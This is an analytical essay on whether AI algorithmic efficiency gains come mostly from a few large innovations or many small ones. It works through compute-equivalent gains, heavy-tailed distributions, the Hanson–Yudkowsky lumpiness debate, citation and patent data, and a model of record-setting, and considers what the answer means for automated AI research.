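# Few large discoveries or many small ones: the size distribution of algorithmic innovations and what it means for automated AI research

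## The question and how the size of an innovation is measured

Training an AI system to a given level of performance takes far less computing power today than it did a decade ago, even without counting improvements in computer chips. Hernandez and Brown (2020) found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that training an image classifier to the accuracy of AlexNet, the system that set off the current interest in neural networks, took 44 times fewer arithmetic operations in 2019 than in 2012. The saving came from innovations, meaning changes to how an AI system is built that improve results for the same amount of computation. An innovation can be a new network design (an architecture), a better procedure for adjusting the network as it learns, cleaner data, or additional training after the main run.

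It is less clear whether most of the saving came from a few large innovations or built up from a great many small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) poses this question for language models and notes that the answer bears on how predictable future gains are and where to look for them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes an older version of the disagreement. One camp holds that people who try to do something in machine learning very quickly get close to the maximum possible efficiency, unless they switch to doing something different. The other camp expects a huge stock of improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and together raise efficiency by orders of magnitude.

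The question matters more now that AI systems do part of the research. These systems can run thousands of small-scale experiments, which use a small model or a short run to predict what would happen at full size. They may be much worse at research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth trying before anyone knows the results. Running many small-scale experiments looks like a good way to make more progress if progress is mostly an accumulation of small improvements. But if it comes mostly from a few unusual ideas, a lab could run a million experiments without finding one of them.

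Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, name "lack of taste" as one reason human labour could remain a bottleneck. They also expect AI to help more where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, than where it takes many, as with new architectures. How far AI can speed up its own improvement therefore depends partly on which kind of work has produced the gains. But the kind of work doesn't settle how much AI can help, because a small test can miss a large gain or happen to reveal one.

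### Compute, loss and scaling curves

Most of the measurements concern language models, particularly pretraining, the first and largest training stage, in which the model learns to predict text. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculations whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The network takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A training algorithm called the optimizer then changes the parameters so that the actual next token gets a higher probability.

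Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

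Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in a body of text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 1/20 has a loss of 3.0. Lower is better, but no model reaches zero, because text can't be predicted perfectly, and the lowest achievable loss is called the irreducible loss.

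A scaling curve shows how the loss of one fixed method falls as training compute rises. To draw one, researchers train the same kind of model at a series of budgets and look for the best split, at each budget, between a larger network and more text. Ho and colleagues start from this formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the irreducible loss, and the other two terms are the penalties for a finite network and finite data. Researchers fit the remaining constants to experiments. When N and D grow in the best proportion, the formula reduces to a power law in compute, L − E = k/C^a. This is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and the exponent a sets its steepness. With a = 0.1, ten times more compute removes about a fifth of the loss above E.

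Much of the evidence compares two architectures, the LSTM ("long short-term memory") and the Transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and stores information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory, which it partly overwrites at every step. Each step depends on the result of the previous one, so the steps can't run in parallel, and anything the model needs from earlier in the text has to fit in that memory. A Transformer, the architecture of most leading models today, processes all the tokens of a training passage in parallel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that its "attention" mechanism helps the model focus on the most relevant parts of the input. A prediction can therefore draw directly on a word far back in the text.

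### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more compute the old method would need to match it. Suppose the old method needs 10^21 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 5 × 10^20 FLOP. The gain is then 2x. On a graph of loss against compute, with compute on a log scale, the new scaling curve lies to the left of the old one, and the horizontal distance between them gives the gain.

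Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the measure to put different improvements on a common scale, because five extra percentage points on one test may be worth much more than five on another. They compare a model that uses the old method and compute C with one that uses the new method and the same C, then estimate the compute C′ at which the old method would have matched the new one. The gain is C′/C. Training a model with the old method at C′ is often too expensive, so the estimate has to come from extending the old method's scaling curve. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, expresses the same idea in dollars. With a 2x "compute multiplier", a result that used to cost $10 million costs $5 million.

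Real systems differ from their predecessors in many ways at once, so researchers use ablations to measure what one component contributes. In an ablation, they remove the component or replace it with its predecessor, then train the model again. Gundlach and colleagues change one component at a time, such as the optimizer, and compare how much compute each version needs to reach a fixed loss. They also retune the learning rate, which sets the size of the optimizer's steps, because a learning rate that suits the new component can make the old one look worse than it is.

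Gains from successive innovations multiply, so their logarithms add. Suppose a method needs 6 × 10^20 FLOP, a first innovation reduces that to 3 × 10^20, and a second reduces it to 10^20. The gains are 2x and 3x, which combine to 6x. In base 10, the log gains are 0.301 and 0.477, which sum to 0.778, the logarithm of 6.

Log gains are also a fairer way to divide credit. If two innovations each reduce the compute needed by 10x, whichever comes first removes 90% of the original compute and the other removes only 9%, although the two are equally good. Each has a log gain of 1 in either order. Amodei roughly sizes the multipliers that AI companies find at 1.2x for a small one, 2x for a medium one and 10x for a very large one, so it takes thirteen small ones to exceed a single very large one.

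Multiplying the sizes of individual innovations gives the correct total if researchers measure each one on top of the ones before it, at the same loss, because the intermediate compute requirements cancel. If they instead measure each one separately, by removing it from a finished modern system, the product can be too high. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run far worse than it did in a Model T. The test then attributes the effects of the mismatch to the old engine alone.

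Effective compute is the training budget multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. For example, a run of 10^22 FLOP using a method with a 5x gain over an older one has an effective compute of 5 × 10^22 FLOP relative to the older method. Hernandez and Brown imagine scaling up the methods of 2012, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning but "nothing more clever than that", until they match the models of 2018. They estimate that over those years the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency improved 25-fold. Multiplying the two gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, which they present as a speculative estimate.

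Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, fits this scheme badly. The research group Epoch AI points out in an essay that distillation moves the curve to the left, because the small model reaches a given ability with little compute. But it doesn't let a developer who has already used 10^25 FLOP on the largest model get a better one with another 10^25 FLOP.

### What the multiplier leaves out

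If the old method's performance levels off below the new method's, no amount of compute will close the gap, and the gain is undefined. The measure therefore works worst for innovations that make something possible for the first time. Hernandez and Brown think that these innovations probably account for more progress than the later efficiency gains that researchers can observe. For example, they say that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of the champion program AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more, but this is a guess, because nobody has tried it. In extreme cases the ratio is so large that it means little, and they recommend looking at the whole scaling curve instead. Byrnes puts changes that don't really count as efficiency gains in a separate category, which includes handling images as well as text and using software tools.

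The measure also leaves out stability. As networks and computer clusters grow, updates to the parameters can blow up or vanish, and memory can run out. Patel and Han (2026), in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that the main contribution of work on model design was to make larger amounts of compute usable, not necessarily to save compute. An innovation of this kind can look nearly worthless in an ablation on a small model, because the model trains without trouble with or without it.

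The gain counts only training compute, so it leaves out the cost of running the finished model. Davidson and colleagues list that cost separately, and an innovation with a large gain can raise it. In one of their cases, the model writes 100 solutions to a math problem and a second model picks the most promising. This helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have, but it made each answer 200 times as expensive. Conversely, an innovation that halves the cost of running a model without changing its training has a gain of 1x, which means no improvement by this measure.

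### Three sources of measured progress

A rise in the measured efficiency of AI training may come from refinements, which improve part of an existing approach, or from a new approach, which replaces the existing one and opens room for refinements of its own. A better optimizer for Transformers is a refinement, while the Transformer itself was a new approach that displaced the LSTM. Whether an innovation is a refinement or a new approach doesn't determine its size. A refinement can bring a large gain, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of algorithms that do worse than their rivals on small budgets and better on large ones.

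Measured efficiency can also rise without a new discovery when an existing innovation is scale-dependent, meaning that its compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* contrasts these with scale-independent innovations, which give the same gain at every scale, so one test is enough to measure it. Researchers need to test a scale-dependent innovation at many scales, because its gain is a function of compute rather than a single number.

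Which case applies depends on the slopes of the scaling curves. If the old and new curves are parallel on logarithmic axes, the gain is the same at every compute budget. Now suppose the loss above the floor falls as 1/C^a with the old method and as 1/C^b with the new one, where b is larger than a. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the ratio of the budgets gives a gain proportional to C^(1 − a/b), where C is the old method's budget. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, the gain grows as the square root of compute. An innovation that gives a 2x gain at 10^20 FLOP would then give 20x at 10^22 and 200x at 10^24, with no further change to the method.

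Byrnes illustrates how this affects measurements of past progress with a hypothetical case in which the Transformer was N times more efficient than the LSTM at 2018 budgets and 10N times more efficient at 2025 budgets, though nobody improved it in between. An analyst who used the LSTM as the baseline would report a tenfold algorithmic improvement over those seven years, while one who used the 2018 Transformer would report none. Both calculations are correct, and the tenfold gain is real in the sense that the compute multiplier an LSTM would need to match the Transformer grew tenfold. But the gain came from larger budgets, so a researcher, human or automated, who had to keep training runs at their 2018 size would never have seen it.

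Refinements, new approaches and bigger budgets all move the line on a chart of efficiency over time in the same direction, so the chart can't be used to tell them apart. Separating them requires both ablations and scaling curves for the old and new methods over the same range of compute.

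## What "heavy-tailed" means when gains multiply

People who think a few discoveries produced most of the progress often describe innovation as heavy-tailed. Under the term's exact statistical definition, the same list of AI innovations can be heavy-tailed in multipliers but not in log gains.

### Heavy tails, power laws and lognormals

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) contrasts human height with the size of towns. Even the most extreme adult heights are within about a factor of two of the average, so the average describes most people fairly well. The average American city, town or village had 8,226 inhabitants in 2000, but this average is of little use because a significant fraction of the population lives in cities several orders of magnitude larger.

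A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value eventually falls more slowly than under any exponential distribution. Under an exponential distribution, that chance shrinks by the same factor for every fixed step upward. If one value in ten is above 5, then one in a hundred is above 10 and one in a thousand is above 15. Maleki Almani (2025), in *Insights into Tail-Based and Order Statistics*, writes the condition for a heavy tail as e^(sx) · P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every s > 0. The exponential distribution does not meet this condition, because the product goes to zero when s is small.

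Two heavy-tailed distributions come up most often. In a power law, or Pareto distribution, P(X > x) = (m/x)^a for all x above a minimum m. Doubling x divides this probability by 2^a, however large x is, and a smaller exponent a means a heavier tail. (The exponent Clauset and colleagues quote is a + 1.) A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. On a graph with two logarithmic axes, the tail of a power law is a straight line, while a lognormal tail bends downward.

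The bend can be very hard to see. Clauset and colleagues generated artificial samples from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, and tested whether they could reject a power law for each. With about 100 values or fewer, they couldn't reject it for any of the three. They also suggest having at least 50 values before trusting an estimate of the exponent. Gundlach and colleagues' account of progress in language models rests on roughly a dozen innovations. The standard formula puts the error in an estimated exponent a at about a/√n, so an exponent of 3 estimated from twelve innovations would have an error of nearly 0.9 either way, assuming the distribution is a power law.

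The choice of distribution matters most for innovations larger than any on the list. Suppose multipliers follow a power law with a minimum of 1x and an exponent of 3, so that half of all innovations exceed 1.26x and one in 100 exceeds 4.6x. A lognormal distribution for the amount by which a gain exceeds 1x can be fitted to the same two points. One innovation in 1,000 exceeds 10x under the power law, compared with about one in 1,100 under the lognormal. No realistic list would be long enough to distinguish these two rates. But one in a million exceeds 100x under the power law, compared with about one in 12 million under the lognormal. A forecast of how often innovations like the Transformer will occur therefore depends heavily on an assumption that we can't check against the data.

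### From multipliers to log gains

One has to pick a unit of gain before asking about the shape of the distribution. On a training run with a fixed target, a 10x innovation saves 90% of the compute and a 1.2x innovation saves 17%, so the larger one is worth about 5 times as much. In log gain, it is worth 12.6 times as much. If the budget stays fixed and the lab counts the extra effective compute, the 10x innovation adds 900% and the 1.2x innovation adds 20%, a ratio of 45.

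Log gains are still the fairest way to divide credit for a total. The other units can be better for other purposes. For example, a company deciding what to pay for a single innovation cares about the money it saves. But changing the unit changes the shape of the distribution, sometimes drastically.

Suppose the multiplier G follows a power law with a minimum of 1x, so that P(G > g) = g^(−a). Let Y be its natural logarithm. Y exceeds y exactly when G exceeds e^y, so

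P(Y > y) = P(G > e^y) = e^(−ay).

This is an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. The multipliers are heavy-tailed and their log gains are not.

With a = 3 and 100 innovations, the median gain is 2^(1/3), or about 1.26x. The average log gain is 1/3, so the expected total log gain is about 33. Because the log gains are exponentially distributed, the gap between the largest and second-largest averages 1/a, the next gap averages 1/(2a), and so on, down to the gap between the smallest and zero, which averages 1/(100a). Adding these gaps gives an expected largest log gain of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100)/3, or 1.73, which is about 5% of the expected total and corresponds to a multiplier of about 5.6x.

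The total in this example is unrealistic, since a log gain of 33 is a multiplier of about 3 × 10^14. But the largest of 100 innovations averages 5% of the total log gain for any exponent a, because the largest log gain and the total are both proportional to 1/a. With a = 0.5, the multipliers have such a heavy tail that their mean is infinite, and the largest of the 100 would be around 32,000x. It would still contribute only about 5% of the log gain, because the other 99 would be much larger too.

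The share does depend on the number of innovations. The largest of 10 averages 29% of the total, and the largest of 1,000 averages 0.75%. So if multipliers follow a power law, progress over a long enough period comes from many innovations, none of which dominates. The case is even clearer if the multipliers are lognormal, because their logarithms follow a bell curve, which has a thinner tail than the exponential.

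### When a single innovation can dominate

One innovation can make up much of the total, however long the list gets, only if the log gains themselves are extremely heavy-tailed. Suppose they follow a power law with an exponent a between 0 and 1. As the list grows, the expected ratio of the sum to its largest term then tends to 1/(1 − a), a 1981 result by Bingham and Teugels that Nguyen (2018) cites in *Contribution of the Extreme Term in the Sum of Samples*. With a = 0.5 the limit is 2, so in a long list the largest innovation makes up at least about half the total on average. With a = 0.8 the limit is 5. The largest innovation's share doesn't shrink toward zero as the list grows, because a longer list is also more likely to contain an even larger innovation.

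This distribution is implausible as a literal description of AI innovations. If the smallest log gain is 0.1 (about 1.1x) and a = 0.5, one innovation in a hundred has a log gain above 1,000, which is a multiplier with more than 400 digits. By comparison, Ho and colleagues estimated that language models improved 22,000x from 2012 to 2023, which is a total log gain of 10. A power law could still describe log gains up to some cutoff, but then the result about the largest term holds only while the list is short enough that the cutoff rarely matters.

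Log gains that follow a power law with an exponent above 1 fall between these extremes. Their mean is finite, and Nguyen cites a proof that the largest term's share then goes to zero as the list grows. The decline can be very slow: with an exponent of 1.5, the list must grow about a thousand times longer for the share to fall tenfold, while with exponential log gains a list 20 times longer is more than enough.

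Another difference would show up in unusually good periods. *Large Deviations Of Sums Mainly Due To Just One Summand* formalises the idea that when independent quantities have power-law tails with an exponent below 2, an exceptionally large total comes mainly from a single term.

The 2021 paper proves the theorem for totals far above the usual range. The theorem would mean that exceptional progress in a decade was usually due to one discovery, even if the largest innovation in an ordinary decade mattered little. If log gains are exponential, however, the largest innovation's average share of the total log gain is the same in good and bad decades, for a given number of innovations.

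### Concentration as a yardstick

Short lists are not enough to determine the shape of a tail, so a more practical measure is concentration, the share of the total log gain that came from the largest innovations. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the log gain in their reconstruction to two innovations. The total gain is 3,360x, and the two innovations contribute factors of 352 and 3.7. In natural logarithms, they account for 5.86 + 1.31 = 7.17 out of 8.12.

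The choice of unit can change such a figure a lot. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) estimates a gain of 20x to 50x for the Transformer, 4.8x to 7x for sparse attention (each token draws on only some of the earlier ones) and about 7x for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. The paper classifies all three as scale-dependent. In its own experiments, three scale-independent changes gave a combined gain of 3.5x. Josephson, a co-author of the study, puts the scale-dependent share of the cumulative gain at "perhaps ~99%" in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) and describes these innovations as the heavy tail.

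Josephson doesn't show the calculation. Multiplying the three scale-dependent estimates gives between 670x and 2,450x. Measured in log gain, the scale-dependent share is 84% to 86%, which leaves about a seventh of the progress to the smaller changes. Dividing either figure by its sum with 3.5x gives a share above 99%, but that calculation adds gains that actually multiply.

Even log gains add up only roughly, because innovations interact. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains they had measured one at a time, they got 21.7x over their LSTM baseline, but all the changes together gave 7.9x, about a third less in log terms. To allow for this, they scaled down the small innovations' gains before calculating shares. Dividing the shortfall differently would change the shares somewhat.

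High concentration is also weaker evidence of a heavy tail than it seems. Under an exponential distribution, which isn't heavy-tailed, the top 20% of innovations still account for 52% of the total and the top 10% for 33%. If there are only three innovations, the largest two account for 89% on average under the same distribution. Gundlach and colleagues' list is longer than that, and with eight exponential log gains the top two would average 55%, so 88% does point to a more unequal distribution. But this is a single list from one history, and Gundlach and colleagues chose which innovations to include.

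If the tail really is a power law, and concentration is measured as the share of the total that comes from a top percentage, small samples mislead in the other direction. *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions* (Taleb and Douady, 2014) shows that the usual estimates of such shares are too low, unstable and very sensitive to sample size. The measured share can rise as the sample grows, even when the underlying process hasn't changed. Someone who compared the top 1%'s share among a few hundred innovations with its share among many thousands might conclude that research had become more dependent on breakthroughs when it hadn't.

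### Amodei's three sizes

Amodei's January 2025 essay is a rare statement about the sizes of innovations from someone who sees a leading company's unpublished results. He writes that companies find small multipliers (1.2x) frequently, medium ones (2x) sometimes and very large ones (10x) "every once in a while". His description suggests a heavy tail, but he doesn't give the counts needed to work out what share of the total gain comes from each size.

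Suppose a company found 20 small multipliers, 5 medium ones and 1 very large one. These counts are invented purely for illustration. If the gains multiply fully, the total is about 12,000x:

| Size | Invented count | Combined gain | Log gain | Share of log gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2x | 20 | 38x | 3.65 | 39% |
| 2x | 5 | 32x | 3.47 | 37% |
| 10x | 1 | 10x | 2.30 | 24% |

The single very large innovation contributes far more than any other, but the rest together account for three quarters of the progress. Adding up percentage improvements instead (20% for each small one, 100% for each medium one and 900% for the very large one) would put its share at half. Other counts fit Amodei's wording equally well and give different shares. The very large multipliers contribute 54% of the log gain if there are 10 small, 3 medium and 2 very large ones, and 18% if there are 40, 5 and 1.

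The statement doesn't determine the exponent of a power law either. If a = 3, gains of at least 2x outnumber gains of at least 10x by 125 to 1, and if a = 1, they do so by 5 to 1. "Sometimes" and "every once in a while" could describe either ratio. His guess that the multipliers combine to about 4x a year doesn't narrow it down, because eight small ones could produce that rate, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* disputes the rate.

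### Different claims under one name

People who call innovation heavy-tailed may be referring to the sizes of innovations, the sense discussed so far. But they may also be referring to timing, people or a particular historical record, and evidence that one of these is heavy-tailed is often not evidence that the others are.

Waiting times between innovations can be heavy-tailed even if every innovation is the same size. A field that found only 2x gains, several in one month and then none for six years, would progress very unevenly without a single large discovery. Innovations could also arrive at a steady pace, with one a hundred times the size of the others. Data on waiting times, which exist for some other fields, therefore can't substitute for data on sizes.

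Unequal skill among researchers is different from unequal size among discoveries. If one person finds thirty 1.2x improvements while most colleagues find one, talent is very unevenly spread but the sizes are all equal. If sizes are heavy-tailed, equally skilled researchers will have very unequal records, because a few of them happen to make the large discoveries. Telling skill from luck takes repeated results from the same people. The difference matters for automation because a lab would gain from running many copies of a skilled AI system, but not from copying one that had only been lucky.

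Finally, the gains in a short historical list can become more concentrated without any new discovery. For example, a list might contain nine innovations that each give 1.2x and one scale-dependent innovation that gives 2x on a small budget and 200x on a budget 10,000 times larger. The scale-dependent innovation contributes 30% of the total log gain on the small budget and 76% on the large one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that much of the measured efficiency gain in AI came from scaling up a handful of innovations in this way.

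## How uneven innovation is in other fields

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog how suddenly powerful AI would arrive. As *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises it, Hanson expected many people to invent and improve technologies gradually over decades. Yudkowsky thought a single system could pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Much of the disagreement is about what Hanson calls lumpiness, which is how far progress comes in a few large advances rather than many small ones. Hanson argued mostly from the record of other fields.

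### The argument over AlphaGo Zero

The debate revived in 2017, when Google DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted it as evidence for his side. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had used two neural networks, one to propose moves and one to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both, learned from no human games, and became superhuman after three days of playing against itself. It did better without any of the knowledge of Go that people had built up over centuries. Yudkowsky reads Hanson as treating such accumulated knowledge as the main obstacle to rapid gains. He also cited the speed of progress, since Go programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to far beyond human level in about two years.

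Hanson answered that computer science has long produced simple, general tools, such as sorting algorithms and linear regression, that beat people at particular tasks, and that AlphaGo Zero was another. He argued that most real problems require complicated combinations of such tools, and that in a complicated system the basic design matters less than the many details.

In a later post, Hanson explained why he expects AI progress to be no lumpier than other research. He says that most of the value in innovation comes from many small advances, according to a large literature, and that computer science has looked the same so far. He also argues that a single large case should barely change our estimate of a distribution, just as we learn little about earthquakes in general from one huge earthquake, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. Finally, he points out that citations, a standard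 measure of research impact, seem to be about equally uneven in all fields.

How much one case should count depends on how much more likely it is in a lumpy field than in a smooth one. If a jump like AlphaGo Zero is three times as likely in a lumpy field, one such jump triples the odds that the field is lumpy, and two independent ones multiply them by nine. A reader of Hanson's reply argued that AlphaGo Zero was more like a third or fourth case, because the same neural-network methods had already had a huge impact on image recognition and on playing Atari games. But successes that share their methods aren't independent. They could be one large innovation applied to several problems, which would still favour Yudkowsky, but less strongly than four independent cases would.

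When Yudkowsky also asked what could change Hanson's mind before it was too late to matter, Hanson proposed checking whether citations in recent machine learning research are more uneven than elsewhere. In an earlier post, Hanson had asked for better evidence, a formal dataset of software innovations and their gains. A reader of that post supplied a very small one. The program that had just beaten the champion at Arimaa, another board game, gained about 400 rating points over its last year of development. A couple of changes added 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. These ratings are logarithmic (400 extra points mean roughly ten times better odds of winning), so shares of the rating gain are comparable to shares of log gain. The top two changes produced about 40% of the improvement, so the gains were uneven but did not come mostly from one change.

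Yudkowsky has since written that the truth turned out to be a more extreme version of the position he had defended. He was surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise, and by how fast such systems improve with more compute. These observations count against the idea that general ability requires many specialised tools. They are weaker evidence about the sizes of innovations, because a gain from extra compute isn't a new discovery.

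### What citations can measure

The claim that all fields have the same citation pattern goes back to *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008). The paper divided each article's citations by the average for its field and year. The citation distributions for fields as different as developmental biology and aerospace engineering then nearly coincided, and a lognormal fitted them well. The variance of the logarithm was 1.3, which implies that the top 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations and the top 10% receive about 44%. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson says that the few most-cited papers account for a relatively small fraction of the total, which is true of the top 1% but hardly of the top 10%.

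Waltman, van Eck and van Raan (2011), in *Universality of citation distributions revisited*, tested the claim on 184 fields and about 750,000 papers from 1999. If all fields were alike, about 10% of the papers in each field would belong to the overall top 10%, and chance would push only about 13 fields below 9% or above 11%, but 55 fields fell outside that range. The share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the materials science of paper and wood. Fields with a high share in 1994 tended to have one in 1999, so the differences weren't just noise. Much of the discrepancy disappeared when they left out uncited papers. They suggest that in some fields a few papers may really matter more.

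According to *Science of science* (2022), Radicchi and Castellano later made the citation distributions of nearly all fields match by using a different formula, which also raises the citation counts to a power estimated from the data. Raising counts to a power changes the spread of their logarithms. If the power differs between two fields, then so does the unevenness of their citations, which is what Hanson wants to compare.

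Even if citations were distributed identically in two fields, the fields could differ in lumpiness, because citations could depend on a paper's rank within its field and not on the size of its contribution. Hanson added this objection to his own post. Suppose the best result of the year is twice as good as a typical one in one field and 100 times as good in another. If researchers in both fields cite the best result most, the second-best next, and so on, the two citation curves can be identical. Hanson thought this would be surprising and wanted clear evidence that lumpiness varies between fields before accepting it. At least part of the effect is plausible, though, because papers that already have many citations attract more, which can produce very unequal counts from fairly similar contributions.

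Newer results on the test that Hanson proposed count somewhat against his view. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, measured how unequal citations are in computer science using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper gets the same number and close to 1 if a single paper gets nearly all of them. The coefficient was flat until 2017, the year of the Transformer, then rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69 before falling slightly. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) finds that the top 20% of AI papers across the sciences receive about 80% of the citations, a more unequal split than among other papers. The lognormal curve above would give them 62%. Neither result is a clean test, since citations also become more concentrated when many people work on the same topic,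 whatever the size of its discoveries.

### Patents and money

Financial returns are far more unequal than citations. Scherer and Harhoff (2000), in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes*, compared eight datasets on inventions from companies and universities and found that the top 10% captured between 48% and 93% of the returns. *Apportioning Value in Patent Portfolio License and Sale Agreements* reports national estimates from 1986 in which the top 10% of patents held 47% of total value in Germany, 56% in the United Kingdom and 69% in France. The bottom half held between 2% and 7%.

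*The size distribution of innovations revisited* (Silverberg and Verspagen, 2004) estimated how heavy the tails are when innovations are measured by patent citations or financial returns. The distributions resembled a lognormal overall but had fatter tails. The power-law exponent was 3 to 5 for patent citations and about 0.7 for financial returns. With an exponent of 0.7, the largest innovation would account for at least about 30% of total returns on average, even in a very long list.

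If more valuable patents always get more citations, exponents of 0.7 for returns and 3 to 5 for citations imply that a patent worth 100 times as much gets only two or three times as many citations. This estimate is rough because the returns and the citations come from different sets of patents, but it suggests that citation counts can greatly understate differences in value. Similar citation curves are therefore poor evidence that innovations are equally uneven in every field.

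The patent studies don't quite refute Hanson's first premise. The top 10% of 100,000 patents is 10,000 patents, so value can be concentrated in a small fraction of innovations and still be spread over thousands of them. Patents also leave out many small improvements that people make on the job, and Hanson believes that most innovation comes from such detailed practice. Counting these improvements would lower the top patents' share of the total value.

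Hanson accepts that one innovation can make a big difference to a single product, but says it makes a much smaller difference to a whole nation, which combines the work of very many teams. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* he describes innovation as smooth on the largest scales and lumpy only close up. An exponent of 0.7, taken literally, would undermine this argument, because a larger economy would also produce larger outliers and averaging would never smooth them out. National growth is fairly steady, which suggests that the power law stops holding above some size, or that an inventor's profits are a poor measure of what an invention adds to growth.

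Profits can be a poor measure of technical importance. IESE Business School describes a 2002 Coca-Cola patent for a system that adds carbonation to drinks on demand. It received only four citations in more than a decade, but ranked in the top 1% of its class for economic value because of the company's scale, distribution and brand. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2018) avoids both money and citation counts by looking for patents whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. This measure still correlates strongly with market value, so profits aren't due only to luck or marketing.

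Pretraining has a single measurable goal, so it looks more like one product than a nation's economy, and Hanson's account allows a few innovations to dominate progress on one product. He would probably resist the comparison, because he argues that broadly capable software, such as an operating system, takes much larger teams and depends less on any one innovation.

### Counting records in nine fields

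Yin and Wang (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, avoided the problem of measuring impact by counting how often people beat the best result so far. They collected 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 |
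| Biomedical computing challenges | 70 | 15,529 |
| Kaggle data science competitions | 2,067 | 5,792,702 |
| TopCoder data science matches | 414 | 188,807 |
| Programming contests on NP-hard problems | 19 | 45,914 |
| Formula 1 circuits | 41 | 589,081 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 |

Each task has a numerical score, such as the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting or an algorithm's performance on an AI benchmark. An attempt sets a record if it beats every earlier attempt at the same task. Three patterns appeared in all nine domains.

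The number of attempts between records is heavy-tailed. Most attempts fall in a few long stretches without a record, and the records come in short bursts. The tail roughly follows a power law with an exponent a between 1 and 2.

The observed number of records also grows at a rate between two extremes. If every attempt were an independent draw from a fixed distribution, attempt number n would be the best so far with probability 1/n, and 10,000 attempts would produce about ten records. If every attempt had the same chance of setting a record, the number of records would be proportional to the number of attempts.

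Finally, new records tend to come soon after recent ones, while a task that has gone many attempts without a record will probably go many more. Early luck therefore doesn't average out, and some tasks end up with far more records than others in the same domain.

Yin and Wang explain all this with a simple model. A solution has a very large number of components, each with a score between 0 and 1, and its overall performance is a weighted sum of those scores. On each new attempt, an innovator makes a radical reset with probability p, which draws new random scores for all the components. Otherwise they make a refinement, which takes the best solution so far and draws a new score for one component. They keep redrawing that component's score until it improves, then move on to the next component.

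This produces bursts because of how hard it is to beat one's own best. When an innovator has already drawn k scores for a component, the next draw beats them all with probability 1/(k + 1). A fresh component is easy to improve, so one success tends to lead to another. After many failures, the chance of success on the next attempt is small, and each further failure makes it smaller. If n is the total number of attempts so far and Q is the number since the last record, the chance of waiting at least another w attempts is roughly

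P(W ≥ w) ≈ 1/(1 + w/n) · 1/(1 + w/Q).

After 1,000 attempts, a drought that has lasted 10 attempts has an 8% chance of lasting at least 100 more. One that has lasted 100 attempts has a 45% chance.

The same reasoning gives the growth rate. The chance that a component takes more than w tries is roughly 1/w, so the average wait over a run of n attempts is about ln n attempts per record. That gives about n/ln n records in total, or around 1,100 for 10,000 attempts, up to a constant factor. Resets add only about ln n records, because each reset has to beat all the previous ones.

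The model fits the three patterns, but this provides little evidence about how important resets are. Yin and Wang show that the main predictions do not depend on p and hold for any share of refinements above zero, including 100%. A field with no resets would therefore show nearly the same growth and clustering. The counts also don't measure the size of each gain, because a gain of a hundredth of a percentage point counts as much as one that halves the error rate.

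The AI data also cover only about 27 algorithms per task, whereas the n/ln n formula describes long-run behavior. And they rank algorithms by benchmark performance without holding training compute fixed, so some of the records may come from larger training runs.

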